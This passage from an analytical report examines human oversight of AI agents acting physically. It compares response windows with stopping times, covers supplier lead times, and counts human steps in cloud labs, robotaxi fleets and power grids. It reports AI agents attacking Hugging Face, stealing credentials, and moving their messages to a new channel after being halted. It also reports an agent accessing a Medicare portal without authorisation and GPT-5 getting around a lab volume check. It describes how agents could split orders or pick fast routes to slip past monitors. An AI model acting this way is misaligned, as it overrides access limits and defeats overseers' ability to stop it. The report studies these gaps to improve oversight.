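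They also reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for authority to act partway through a plan already running. They answer the suggestion that better tools will solve the problem by arguing that explanations require the same attention that long use of agents erodes. In an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a better interface made people faster and more confident but hardly more accurate. This result is consistent with that argument, though the experiment was too short to show attention eroding.

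A direct test would plant the same bad actions in sessions with manual approval and sessions with auto-approval, then compare how many of those actions people stopped before they took effect. Interruption rates can't replace this test, because people interrupt out of impatience as well as to stop bad actions.

The case for monitoring is weaker for physical effects than for code. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the output before releasing it. A developer who notices a bad edit after ten minutes can usually restore the old version, but nobody can undo a chemical reaction that has already happened.

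Anthropic objects to rules that cover every action, and most of its objection would not apply to a narrower rule. If only irreversible actions needed an informed approval, the rule would have covered about eight in every thousand calls in Anthropic's sample. An approver who sees so few requests has a better chance of reading them. The difficulty would be deciding beforehand which calls are irreversible, since an order that looks harmless to the approver may be impossible to recall once the lorry has left.

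## Time from order to physical outcome, and time to stop it

A bad order that gets past every approver does no harm if somebody stops it before it has a physical effect. The response window is the time from the order to the last moment people can still prevent that effect. The stopping time is how long they need to notice the order, decide to act and halt it. The margin is the response window minus the stopping time, and if it is negative, people can't stop the order in time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly compares time available with time required in a nuclear plant.

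### Where the clock starts and stops

The best time to start the clock is when the agent places the order, because both buyer and seller have a timestamp for it. The agent may decide to buy days earlier, but outsiders can't reliably observe that decision. Payments are timestamped too, but a card payment usually comes before production, while an invoice may be paid after delivery, so starting the clock at payment could make the measured times for two identical orders differ by weeks.

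Sellers start counting turnaround time after the order is placed. SendCutSend, which cuts parts from customers' uploaded drawings, starts processing an order the same day only if it arrives by noon Pacific time, Monday to Friday, and starts production only after approving the files. An order placed at 12:10 on a Friday therefore waits until Monday. The company's published times also end when the parcel ships, so a monitoring report that uses them omits both the initial wait and the delivery time.

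The time after an order can be measured to the physical effect or to the last moment when someone could have prevented it, and these can be days apart. Xometry, a marketplace that passes orders to machine shops, has each part made on demand and warns that customers may be unable to cancel. They can write in within four hours to discuss changes, but Xometry doesn't guarantee any. If cancelling were the buyer's only way to stop the order, the buyer could have almost no time to do so, even if the part arrived three days later.

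Buyers usually have later chances to stop an order. USPS, the American postal service, lets a sender stop most domestic parcels for a fee until they are out for delivery. The buyer has to reach the supplier first, because the supplier is the sender. Urgent services may be the hardest to interrupt. In December 2025, UPS let senders intercept parcels before the first delivery attempt, except those sent by its Express Critical service. Its later wording limits interception to "eligible" shipments and no longer names the exception, so UPS customers have to check whether each parcel qualifies.

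At the waterworks in the earlier example, the fitter could also decline to install the impeller, so the staff's response window stays open until the pump restarts. They would lose that chance if the agent sent the part to an address they do not control. A response window therefore depends on who can intervene and how, and a record of it should name those people.

### Why the fastest orders matter more than the average

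An unofficial reprint of the Institute for Supply Management's survey of purchasing managers in the United States (ISM, 2025) gives average lead times for October 2025 of 47 days for maintenance and repair supplies, 80 days for production materials and 168 days for capital expenditures. A spare impeller would count as a maintenance and repair supply, and 47 days seems to leave plenty of time to catch a mistake. Custom parts can be made much faster. Protolabs' *Lead Times*, a manufacturer's table of production times for such parts, lists three days as standard for a machined part and same-day production as an option when available.

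Both figures can be right. The average covers everything buyers commit to in advance, including non-urgent purchases. It helps companies plan their stock but is almost useless for detecting fast routes. If 2% of orders that used to take 47 days now took one day, the average would fall to about 46 days, a smaller change than the two-day drop ISM reported between September and October.

People trying to stop a bad order need to know whether it is among the 2%. The agent can choose the route, as it can with approvals. It can pay a rush fee, or order at 11:50 on a Monday instead of late on a Friday.

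A better figure is the time within which the fastest 5% of orders reach their physical effect. A random sample of 59 orders has a 95% chance of including at least one of these, since 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. Someone should check the shortest times by hand, because a clerk may have entered an order that seems to have taken ten minutes after the part had already arrived. The fastest orders may also be trivial, such as a box of screws from the shop next door, so the comparison should cover only orders with the same physical effect.

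Company records contain only the routes people have tried. If nobody at a waterworks has ever paid for overnight delivery, its logs will not show how fast an agent could get a part. Published express delivery options provide some of this missing information, and a test purchase can confirm it.

### What the delay consists of

For a manufactured part,

delay = waiting for people + queueing + transport + physical process

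Waiting for people is usually the easiest part of the delay to automate. SendCutSend cuts parts seven days a week, but its engineers review orders only from Monday to Friday, so a drawing can wait all weekend while the machines run. Diagnosis can take longer. *Process-pump impeller*, a case study by the engineering company Baker Hughes, describes an impeller that failed at a French refinery, where the original manufacturer spent two weeks working out what was wrong. Protolabs' *Online CNC Machining Service for Custom Parts* describes software that analyses an uploaded design for features that are hard to machine. This is much like the automatic quoting in the waterworks example. The software checks whether the company can make the part, but not whether the part should be made.

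Queueing time depends on spare capacity. An ordinary machine shop takes longer when it has more work than it can handle. A product manager at Protolabs told Design World that the company keeps more machines than it needs, so a part that takes three days this month will take three days next month, whatever the demand. Automation probably makes this affordable because the company isn't also paying idle machinists, though it still has to buy the extra machines. Customers can also pay for a shorter wait. Xometry gives rush orders the highest priority, which may delay other orders.

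Transport is already fast for small things. FedEx offers delivery within hours between any two US addresses, every day of the year, if a flight is available, according to its *Same day shipping and delivery services across the U.S*. It has since added a same-day local service, according to KSL's *FedEx launches same-day delivery service amid US delivery race*. Driverless vans would save little time on a journey that is mostly a flight, and much less than keeping stock near the customer would.

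Software can shorten the physical process less than any other part, although engineers can sometimes replace it with a faster one. Pumps & Systems, a trade magazine, reports that 3D printing produces the moulds and cores for a pump casting in about 48 hours, while a traditional wooden pattern takes two to six weeks. Baker Hughes replaced the refinery's impeller in six weeks by scanning the old one and printing a new one, whereas casting typically takes 120 days. Some of the six weeks went to engineers redesigning the part and analysing how fluid would flow through it, work that better software might shorten.

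Published figures rarely separate these components. Anodizing, a treatment that hardens the surface of aluminium, adds seven to ten days at SendCutSend. At Protolabs it adds five days on one machining service and none on another if the finish is black or clear. The chemistry can't differ that much, so most of the extra time is probably queueing, transport to another firm or planned slack. A company could remove that extra time without new technology.

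Protolabs also publishes lead times that allow a rough comparison between more and less automated production. Parts take 1 to 3 days from its automated factory, 4 to 15 days from a traditional factory, and 5 to more than 20 days through its network of outside manufacturers. Some of the difference reflects harder work, because the slower options offer tolerances as tight as a thousandth of an inch, compared with five thousandths at the automated factory. Still, a customer who can accept the looser tolerance may get the part in days instead of weeks.

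### Times for the pump part

The time the waterworks' impeller takes depends on its size, shape and metal. The table combines published production times with delivery times but leaves out weekends, approvals and installation.

| How the supplier provides the impeller | Time to make it | Delivery | Roughly in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From stock | None | Same-day courier (FedEx) | Hours |
| Rush machining | Same day to one working day (Protolabs, Xometry) | Overnight | 1–2 days |
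| Standard machining | 3 days (Protolabs) | Two days | 5 days |
| 3D printing in stainless steel | 5 or 10 days (Protolabs) | One to two days | 6–12 days |
| Conventional casting | 120 days (Baker Hughes) | Small by comparison | 4 months |

The rush times are the fastest that sellers offer, and many parts do not qualify. SendCutSend accepts rush orders only up to 65 pounds, in certain materials, and with a limited number of finishing steps. It refunds the customer if it misses its production deadline but takes no responsibility for late delivery by the carrier. An impeller with enclosed vanes may be impossible to mill from a solid block, which would rule out the second and third rows.

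Suppose the part is simple enough to machine, the purchasing engineer and the supplier's engineer each take one working day to approve the order, and the fitter needs half a day. With standard machining, the new impeller is running after 7.5 working days. The spending limit and the automatic quoting remove both approvals and cut this to 5.5 days. If the supplier also has the part in stock and a courier delivers it in half a day, the total falls to one working day.

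Stocking the part saved 4.5 days without removing any approvals, while the changes that removed both approvals saved only two days, so neither the number of approvals nor the length of the delay can substitute for the other.

Suppose the waterworks checks its agent's purchases every Monday morning, and the agent places a bad order just after one check. The next check is five working days later. On the original route, two engineers would have had a chance to refuse the order by then, and staff would still have 2.5 working days to decide and halt it. On the new route, the wrong impeller would already have been turning for four working days, even though staff are just as careful and the weekly check hasn't changed.

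For some orders, friction (anything outside the AI system that slows an order on its way to a physical effect) still leaves people time to respond. Formnext, a trade fair for 3D printing, describes 14 large nickel-alloy impellers that the pump maker KSB printed for a North Sea oil platform. Even with printing, delivery took nine weeks, and casting would typically have taken six to eight months. Someone checking orders weekly would have plenty of time to catch a bad order for parts like these. There may be much less time if the harm requires only something already in a warehouse.

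### Equipment already in place

If a waterworks lets its AI agent set the speed of a pump, a command can take effect within seconds because nobody has to make or deliver anything. People spent months choosing the pump, installing it and connecting it to the network, but they don't have to repeat that work for each command. A survey of delivery times would miss these commands, since nobody places a purchase order to change a pump's speed.

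Some physical effects can still be prevented after an order is carried out. If the agent wrongly closes the valve that feeds a town's reservoir, the valve shuts at once, but a reservoir that holds eight hours of water gives people up to eight hours to reopen it before the taps run dry. They have almost no time to prevent damage from the sudden closure itself. The time available varies in the same way in laboratories, vehicle fleets and power networks.

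A connected device therefore changes the response window for every order it can receive, including orders its buyers did not anticipate. An inventory of installed equipment, listing the commands that agents can send to each item, would show more about short windows than supplier lead times would.

### Many effects instead of one

Some harms require many physical effects, such as a thousand delivered devices. If one order takes *T* days and the channel (the route by which orders become physical effects) can complete *q* of them per day, the time to *N* effects is roughly

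*T* + *N*/*q*

Suppose each order takes *T* = 2 days to produce its physical outcome, and there are *N* = 1,000 orders. With capacity for 50 orders a day, completing them all takes 2 + 20 = 22 days. With capacity for 1,000 a day, it takes 2 + 1 = 3 days. The total falls by 19 days, but the logged time from order to outcome stays at two days for each order. Halving *T* while keeping capacity at 50 a day would save only one day.

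In a chain of steps, *q* is the capacity of the slowest step. If a factory can make 1,000 devices a day but fitters can install only 50, the total stays at about 22 days. KSB's impellers took 76 hours each to print. If one printer made all 14, one after another, printing would take about 44 of the 63 days before delivery, and a second printer would save about 22 days.

A buyer can get more capacity from existing suppliers by splitting an order among them. Twenty workshops that can each make 50 parts a day can together make 1,000 a day, without anyone building a factory. Each workshop sees an order for only 50 parts, so none has reason to ask why somebody wants 1,000. Measuring *q* at a single supplier would miss this. SendCutSend warns that orders of 100 or more parts may take two to four days longer, and an agent that spreads its orders around might avoid that delay.

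The formula assumes that the agent places all its orders at once and that capacity stays constant. In practice, suppliers run out of material, and transport companies have limits too. Even a factory with spare machines has a finite number of them, although Protolabs calls its approach an "infinite capacity model". The estimate is therefore most useful for finding which step delays a large order and what would happen if that step became ten times faster.

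The same quantities can be used to estimate how many effects occur before people can stop the process. If stopping it takes *S* days and *S* is longer than *T*, about *q* × (*S* − *T*) effects occur by then, up to the total of *N*. With *T* = 2, *S* = 5 and *N* = 1,000, a capacity of 50 a day gives 150 effects and a capacity of 1,000 a day gives all 1,000. In both cases the process stops three days after the first effect, but at the lower capacity people can still prevent the other 850.

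### Detection, decision and halt

The time to stop an order consists of detection, decision and halting. Detection lasts until someone able to stop the order knows about the problem, so an unread warning does not count. The decision includes confirming the problem, weighing the consequences of stopping and finding someone with the authority to stop the order. Halting lasts until the stop takes effect.

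The withdrawal of a faulty software update by CrowdStrike, a security company, is one of the best-documented examples of a fast response. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released the routine update to its program on customers' Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The company withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, but more than eight million devices had crashed, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports. Physical disruption followed where people could not work without those computers, for instance at airlines that had to ground flights.

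Detection, decision and halt took 78 minutes in total, which is quick by most standards but was far too slow here because the equipment was already in place and could receive the update almost at once. On average, more than 100,000 devices crashed for every minute of delay. Detection was also unusually easy, since a crashed computer is hard to miss. An order for the wrong impeller is harder to detect because it looks much like an order for the right one.

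Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair the others. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gives workaround steps for machines that kept crashing before they could download the correction. About 99% of sensors of the affected type were online again by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). The company withdrew the update in little over an hour, but recovery took ten days, so a record of stopping times should list the two separately.

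According to The Stack, CrowdStrike relied on an automated validator to approve the update and did not test it on real machines first through a staged rollout. In the formula, a staged rollout lowers *q* during the first hours. If the company had sent the update to 1% of the eight million machines that crashed and waited two hours, about 80,000 would have crashed, if staff had noticed just as quickly. They might have been slower, because fewer customers would have called.

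Two incidents in 2026 show how long detection can take when the fault is less obvious. Both had only digital effects, so they are evidence only about detection, not about how quickly an order becomes a physical event.

In the first, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

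OpenAI did not realise until nine days after the attack began that it and Hugging Face were dealing with the same incident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the dates from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI began investigating activity inside its own systems on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, and it made the connection when it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

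The target of the attack therefore noticed it well before the agents' operator did. Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but only OpenAI could shut the agents down. Similarly, a supplier can refuse a suspicious order but cannot prevent the agent from trying another supplier. Unless the supplier tells the agent's owner, its detection does little to help the owner stop the agent.

An early halt can also be temporary. On 4 July, after an outage, OpenAI revoked compromised credentials and deleted the messages that its agents were leaving for one another. Measured that day, the halt would have counted as a success, but Willison reports that the agents had found another way to communicate by 8 July.

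Detection took much longer in the second incident, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the access to 18 June, when it was already early on 19 June in eastern Australia. The later dates come from government emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order.

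| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it, which existed by 12 August | At most 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email's arrival until staff saw it on 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| From then until the agency took the portal offline on 15 September | Just over 4 days |

The people who could take the portal offline did not know for about 84 days that they might need to. OpenAI found the access only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs, so the delay depended on when someone decided to look. OpenAI said it had not emailed sooner because it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. The email went to a public address for security tips, which staff checked daily.

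The last four days are weak evidence of how fast the agency could act in an emergency. They included a weekend, the agency rated the incident as low impact, and the agent's access had ended long before. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. A more alarming message might have led to a much faster response, although it would still have had to wait for the same sweep.

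Neither incident gives a typical detection time. Serious incidents attract attention, which probably makes detection look faster than usual, but long delays make better news stories, which can make it look slower. Undiscovered bad orders are missing from the data, so the average for detected cases will tend to be too short, especially soon after an organisation starts keeping records.

Organisations can measure their stopping times with drills. Someone places a harmless wrong order without warning the people who should catch it, and records separately when they notice, when they decide and when the order stops. For the pump part, the order could be for an impeller of the wrong size, with the supplier told beforehand. Some drills should start on a Friday evening. As with requests planted to test approvers, a few drills give only a rough estimate, and staff who expect a drill will do better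 than usual.

The slowest responses and the fastest orders both matter because people can be too late when the two coincide, even if the average margin is comfortable. Suppose a tenth of orders leave 2 days to respond and the rest leave 20, while people stop four fifths of bad orders in 1 day and need 10 days for the others. The average window is 18.2 days and the average stopping time is 2.8 days, leaving an average margin of 15.4 days. But people are too late whenever a bad order that needs 10 days to stop has a 2-day window. This happens for 2% of bad orders if stopping time and window are unrelated, and for 20% if an agent always takes the fast route.

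Weekends can lengthen the time it takes to stop an order without lengthening the window for stopping it. SendCutSend can cut a part on Saturday if its engineers reviewed the drawing on Friday, and FedEx will carry a stocked part on a Sunday, while the person who might have noticed the mistake is off work until Monday.

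## Human steps left in laboratories, vehicle fleets and power systems

Automated laboratories, driverless vehicle fleets and power networks already have equipment through which an AI decision can have a physical effect. People still work in all three, in different roles. Laboratory staff mostly prepare and load materials, remote staff give guidance to cars when it is requested, and US law reserves the controls of a nuclear reactor for licensed operators. Adding up the human steps across the three would hide these differences.

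### Laboratories

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers run remotely through software. OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to one in Boston that belongs to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture that contains the working parts of cells but no living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the work in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

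Each round had four stages.

1. GPT-5 designed experiments for plastic plates with 384 small wells, choosing what went into the wells.
2. A program checked each design against fixed rules on layout, control samples, volumes and available ingredients. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the laboratory needed, because some failed this check.
3. Ginkgo's software turned the chosen designs into instructions for robots, which mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured the protein.
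4. The software returned the measurements to GPT-5, which analysed them and designed the next round.

Six rounds took six months and tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) attributes more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates to the six rounds, but Smith and colleagues give those numbers as totals for the whole project. The cheapest mixture produced a test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

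GPT-5 had human help in achieving this. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff changed the DNA template and improved the cell extract. Before the fourth, the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper that reported the $698 result. Costs fell sharply in that round, but how much each change contributed is unknown. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Buntz (2026) also cautions against crediting AI with all of the gains. The $422 figure comes from tests in 2-millilitre tubes, and where the paper describes such a retest, staff did it by hand.

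The result covers one protein in one system. When the researchers used one of the best mixtures to make twelve other proteins, a standard laboratory test showed only six of them clearly.

#### What people still did

The paper says that human intervention was mostly limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials. This fairly describes a single run but leaves out work staff did between runs or before the first one. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols, grew and broke open the bacteria for the cell extract, and paid another company to produce the DNA in bulk. When the first results varied too much, the staff tested by hand which solutions were clogging or dispensing badly, and changed the recipes. They also bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, if a supplier sold them.

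Most of these are labour steps. Someone must load each plate before it can run, but a protocol can serve hundreds of plates once somebody has written it. A count for one plate would therefore include the loading but not the writing, while a count for a new kind of experiment would include both.

Nobody appears to have approved individual plates, so the minimum number of informed approvals per plate was probably zero. In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored the designs. In the next two, the system picked at random among designs that had passed the program's check. In the last, selection depended on how well GPT-5's reasoning met a rubric written by human experts.

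However, the staff had given a standing authorisation with narrow limits. They could not have predicted a particular mixture, but they knew that every reaction would have a volume of 20 microlitres and contain only ingredients on their list. By comparison, a budget of 2,000 euros for "parts" permits a much wider range of actions. The list, the robot protocols and the checking program set the limits, so a longer list or a protocol written by an agent would loosen them without changing the number of approvals.

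Two of the 480 plates (0.4%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 1.5%) had serious design flaws that the researchers found only after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 got around a required volume and overfilled the wells. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in each well. The only harm was the two wasted plates, and the staff updated the check to prevent the first flaw from happening again. The check had been designed to test whether the robots could carry out a design, so a flawed design could still pass.

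#### Who reviews an incoming order

OpenAI's experiment was a partnership, so it is weak evidence of how laboratories treat orders from strangers. According to a feature carried by Softnews, cloud laboratories say they review all planned experiments and can flag or reject any that look illegal or dangerous. It is unclear from this whether a person or a program does the reviewing, and only review by a person would count as a human step. Ginkgo Bioworks announced that its public cloud service launched with an AI agent that immediately told customers whether the laboratory could run their protocol and at what price. Like the automatic quoting in the waterworks example, this is a commercial check rather than a safety check, and Ginkgo may well do a separate safety review.

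Legal support for such reviews looks weak. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends screening both requests and customers, and calls for standards and legislation to make this universal. According to a commentary in MedBound Times, rules on biological research do not account for AI-driven automation, and AI rules do not specifically address biology. If so, a review of incoming orders often depends only on company policy.

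#### How long an experiment takes

The reactions usually incubated for 20 hours, though this could stretch to 30 when the laboratory was busy, and some plates went into a different incubator for six. Suppose a supervisor checks the running experiments once a day and can stop any of them at once. If experiments start at random times, the check falls within a 20-hour incubation 83% of the time (20/24) and within a six-hour one 25% of the time. Choosing the faster incubator would remove much of the supervisor's chance to intervene without changing any human step.

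The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each. Incubation was a small part of that. Some of the time went on running 48, 62 and 128 plates, and some presumably on preparing materials and analysing results. An agent that needed one plate would not have to wait for a whole round. By October 2026 scientists were submitting protocols to Ginkgo's laboratory and getting data the next day, according to a press release by Araceli Biosciences and Ginkgo Bioworks (2026). The companies have an interest in reporting a fast turnaround, and it may not apply to every protocol, but next-day data is consistent with a 20-hour incubation.

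#### What has changed

In laboratories, software has taken over more of the planning and programming than of the physical handling. *What are Cloud Labs?*, an earlier guide from the Royal Society of Biology, reports that new users of the Emerald service needed around ten experiments to feel comfortable with it. At Strateos, another service, even a ready-made workflow could take weeks to set up. Ginkgo now accepts protocols in ordinary language, so customers no longer need to learn the laboratory's software first, though they still need some knowledge to write a protocol.

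AutoDNA, a laboratory system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, leaves fewer steps to people. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented it in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, and *Nature* published the research on 4 November 2026. 江 (2026) reports in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* that experts at earlier automated laboratories configured the instruments, fixed the procedure and set the rules for improving it. AutoDNA's agents search the literature, choose reagents, design the experiment, write the code, run the hardware and revise the plan. The important difference from the Ginkgo experiment is that agents write the code. At Ginkgo, people wrote every robot protocol, which limited what GPT-5 could request.

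In one demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital data in DNA and read it back correctly, using 11,382 hardware operations. This shows that the equipment can complete a long procedure, but not that it did so without human help, because the paper gives no figures for manual loading or how often people intervened.

The people who remain may also know less about the experiments. The Guardian reported in 2022 that Emerald first employed scientists and technicians on its laboratory floor, but they had too little to do, and the company replaced them mostly with former Amazon workers. The number of labour steps would not change, but someone without a chemist's training is less likely to notice an alarming combination in the bottles they carry. In other laboratories, experts are still on call but no longer in the room. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes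 machines that work around the clock.

The US National Science Foundation is setting up a national network of 20 programmable cloud laboratories, according to Asimov (2026), a biotechnology company that is helping to equip one of them. The laboratories' rules on review and on access for agents could matter more than any one company's.

### Vehicle fleets

A driverless taxi steers, brakes and accelerates without a person, and a remote worker can advise it when it is unsure what to do. Waymo, the leading US operator, published the most detailed figures available on remote staff after Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about theirs. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Each week, its cars drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000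 rides.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of these workers are in the Philippines and half in Arizona and Michigan. The US staff include an emergency team that responds to collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. This team is part of the 70, so fewer than 70 people are available for ordinary questions.

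#### Staff per vehicle, requests per mile and the power to veto

Waymo's numbers work out to one worker for about 43 vehicles. Futurism puts it at 41, apparently because of a division error. The ratio shows roughly how much labour the fleet needs on standby, but not how often the cars need help, because a worker could be answering questions constantly or waiting for most of the shift.

Requests per mile measures how often the software reaches its limits. The two are related through the time that staff spend on each request:

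requests per mile = (*A* × *u*) / (*M* × *h*)

Here *A* is the number of workers on duty, *u* is the share of their time spent on requests, *M* is the miles the fleet drives per hour, and *h* is the hours spent on one request. For Waymo, *A* is 70 and *M* is about 23,800, which is the fleet's weekly mileage divided by the 168 hours in a week. The values of *u* and *h* are not public.

A ratio of one worker to 43 vehicles could mean that the cars request help about once every 6 miles, if staff are busy half the time and each request takes 30 seconds. It could also mean about once every 57 miles, if staff are busy a tenth of the time and each request takes a minute. The ratio can also improve without any improvement in driving, for instance if the company buys cars that stay parked or makes its staff work faster.

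The public figures do limit how much attention workers can give each ride. Seventy workers on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or at most 1.8 minutes per ride, including time spent waiting. They could not watch every journey throughout, which supports Waymo's claim that its software does the driving, but 1.8 minutes per ride would still give them time to answer many questions.

All seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) refused to say how often remote staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Even if they published rates, comparing them would require a common definition, because a car that asks for confirmation while already slowing down might count as a request at one company and not at another.

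A person has veto power if their decision prevails when they and the software disagree. Waymo says its software may use or reject the advice its staff give, so by its account the software can overrule them. Neither the staffing ratio nor the rate of help requests shows whether staff have a veto, because a fleet's software could request help constantly without letting staff refuse anything, or request it very rarely and follow every answer.

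Some remote staff have more direct control. Waymo said certain US workers could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but had never done so outside training (Reuters, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. A person is driving in that mode, so the count should treat it separately from advice.

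All seven companies claimed that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office cites a case that casts doubt on this. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. One case can't establish a failure rate, and the car presumably rejects some bad advice that nobody hears about. But the case shows that a remote answer can determine what the car does, so "advice" understates the worker's part in at least some decisions.

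#### Which human steps are mandatory

A driverless car on an ordinary stretch of road involves no human step, since it would keep driving even if no remote worker were paying attention. When the car stops and waits for a remote worker's answer, there is one human step. But the car's software triggers the request, so this counts as an escalation and the minimum stays at zero.

No federal standards govern remote assistance, according to Markey's office, though states may set their own conditions. The human step therefore exists mainly because companies designed their cars to request help. Markey has called on the federal road-safety regulator to investigate and is working on legislation. A rule on remote assistants' licences or response times would affect the quality of their answers. A rule would raise the minimum number of human steps only if it required the car to stop and wait for a person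 in specified situations.

#### Delay between car and worker

Waymo told Markey that its one-way delay averages 150 milliseconds for its US staff and 250 for those in the Philippines. At 30 mph, a car travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. Other companies' averages ranged from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 at Motional for signals from the car, and the worst cases were 333 at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office cites research showing that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote advice, where the car keeps control of the brakes.

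These numbers cover only the network delay. A person also has to notice the request, look at the camera images and decide, which probably takes much longer than a quarter of a second. The companies' answers to Markey don't include these response times. Several companies say that a car that can't reach its remote worker in time will usually pull over, which makes a slow answer less dangerous mainly where stopping is safe.

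To judge whether people could stop a bad order sent to a whole fleet, a monitoring body would also need to know how much time passes between a decision to halt the fleet and the last car stopping safely. The staffing ratio and the network delay don't measure this. The halt would take longer still if people had to go to the cars one by one.

The February figures are also a single measurement. A second staffing ratio would show a trend in labour only if it counted the same jobs and vehicles as the first. Tracking how much help the cars need would require the request rate.

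### Power systems

Electricity networks acted without people long before language models existed. When a tree falls on a power line, a protective relay (a device that measures current and voltage) detects the fault and opens a circuit breaker in a fraction of a second. On many lines, the breaker then closes again automatically to test whether the fault has cleared. If it has not, the damaged section stays disconnected until a crew repairs it.

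When part of a power line is damaged, switches on either side of the fault can isolate it, and another switch can supply the undamaged sections from a neighbouring line before the repair is finished. Engineers call the automated version fault location, isolation and service restoration. The software can propose the switching for a control-room operator to confirm, which allows for informed approval, or it can carry out the switching without approval.

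The comparison below has no measured restoration times for the two modes, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose the software takes 30 seconds to find a fault and plan the switching, the switches take another 30 seconds, and an operator needs four minutes to confirm. Power returns after five minutes with the operator's confirmation and after one minute without it. If a storm causes 20 faults at once, a single operator needs 80 minutes to confirm all the plans, while the automatic mode might still take about one minute. An average over calm days would not show this delay. During such a storm, a utility also has the most reason to turn confirmation off, and an operator has the least time to read each proposal.

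The confirmation delays the return of power, but it also protects people. Closing the wrong switch can send current into a fallen cable or a line where a crew is working. Removing the confirmation therefore adds a safety risk, even for customers who get their power back sooner.

#### Fixed logic and AI

Most of this automation follows fixed logic, unlike an agent that chooses how to reach a goal. A relay trips when a measurement crosses a limit an engineer has set, so the same readings always produce the same action. Restoration software can be more elaborate, but it usually works through a defined set of switches and constraints.

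When a relay opens a breaker, no AI system has decided anything. Counting the absence of a person as AI progress would credit AI with a change that engineers made decades earlier. The indicator should still include fixed automation, because an AI agent with permission to send switching commands or change a relay's settings could operate the breaker without anyone else having to act. The important change in that case would be the agent's new access to the equipment.

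Fixed logic can also block an agent. An interlock that prevents a switch from closing onto an earthed line works the same way whether the command comes from a person or a model. The record should list interlocks and other automated checks beside the approvals, and show whether a person, fixed logic or an AI model makes each decision. In the Ginkgo laboratory, an AI model designed the plates and fixed code checked them, whereas in a driverless car the AI itself makes many of the judgements.

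#### Licensed operators at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have some of the strictest legal requirements for human involvement. Section 50.54 of the NRC's regulations allows only licensed operators, and trainees under their direction, to handle a reactor's controls. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Staff may use other equipment that could change the reactor's power only with that operator's knowledge and consent. This consent rule comes close to a legal definition of informed approval.

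Raising a reactor's power by hand counts as a human step, but the operator's mere presence does not, because the reactor would keep running for a while if the operator fell asleep. An emergency shutdown may need no human step, since the protection system inserts the control rods within seconds when a measurement crosses a preset limit. The plant thus requires people for some actions that could increase danger but not for one that reduces it. Counting both kinds of action together would make the plant look more automated and less safe than it is.

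In October 2024 the NRC proposed separate rules for advanced reactors, known as Part 53. At plants whose safety does not depend on what operators do, the proposal would replace individual licences, for which the NRC examines each candidate, with a general licence for people who complete the plant's own approved training programme. The number of human steps might stay the same, since a person would still be at work, but the plant would judge competence instead of the regulator. Only the final rule is mandatory, and its staffing terms may differ from those proposed.

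### The three channels compared

In the table, "missing" means the comparison lacks a sourced figure. Some of the missing figures probably exist, for instance in utilities' outage records. The companies that run driverless vehicles have refused to release theirs.

| | Laboratories (GPT-5 at Ginkgo) | Vehicle fleets (Waymo) | Power systems |
|---|---|---|---|
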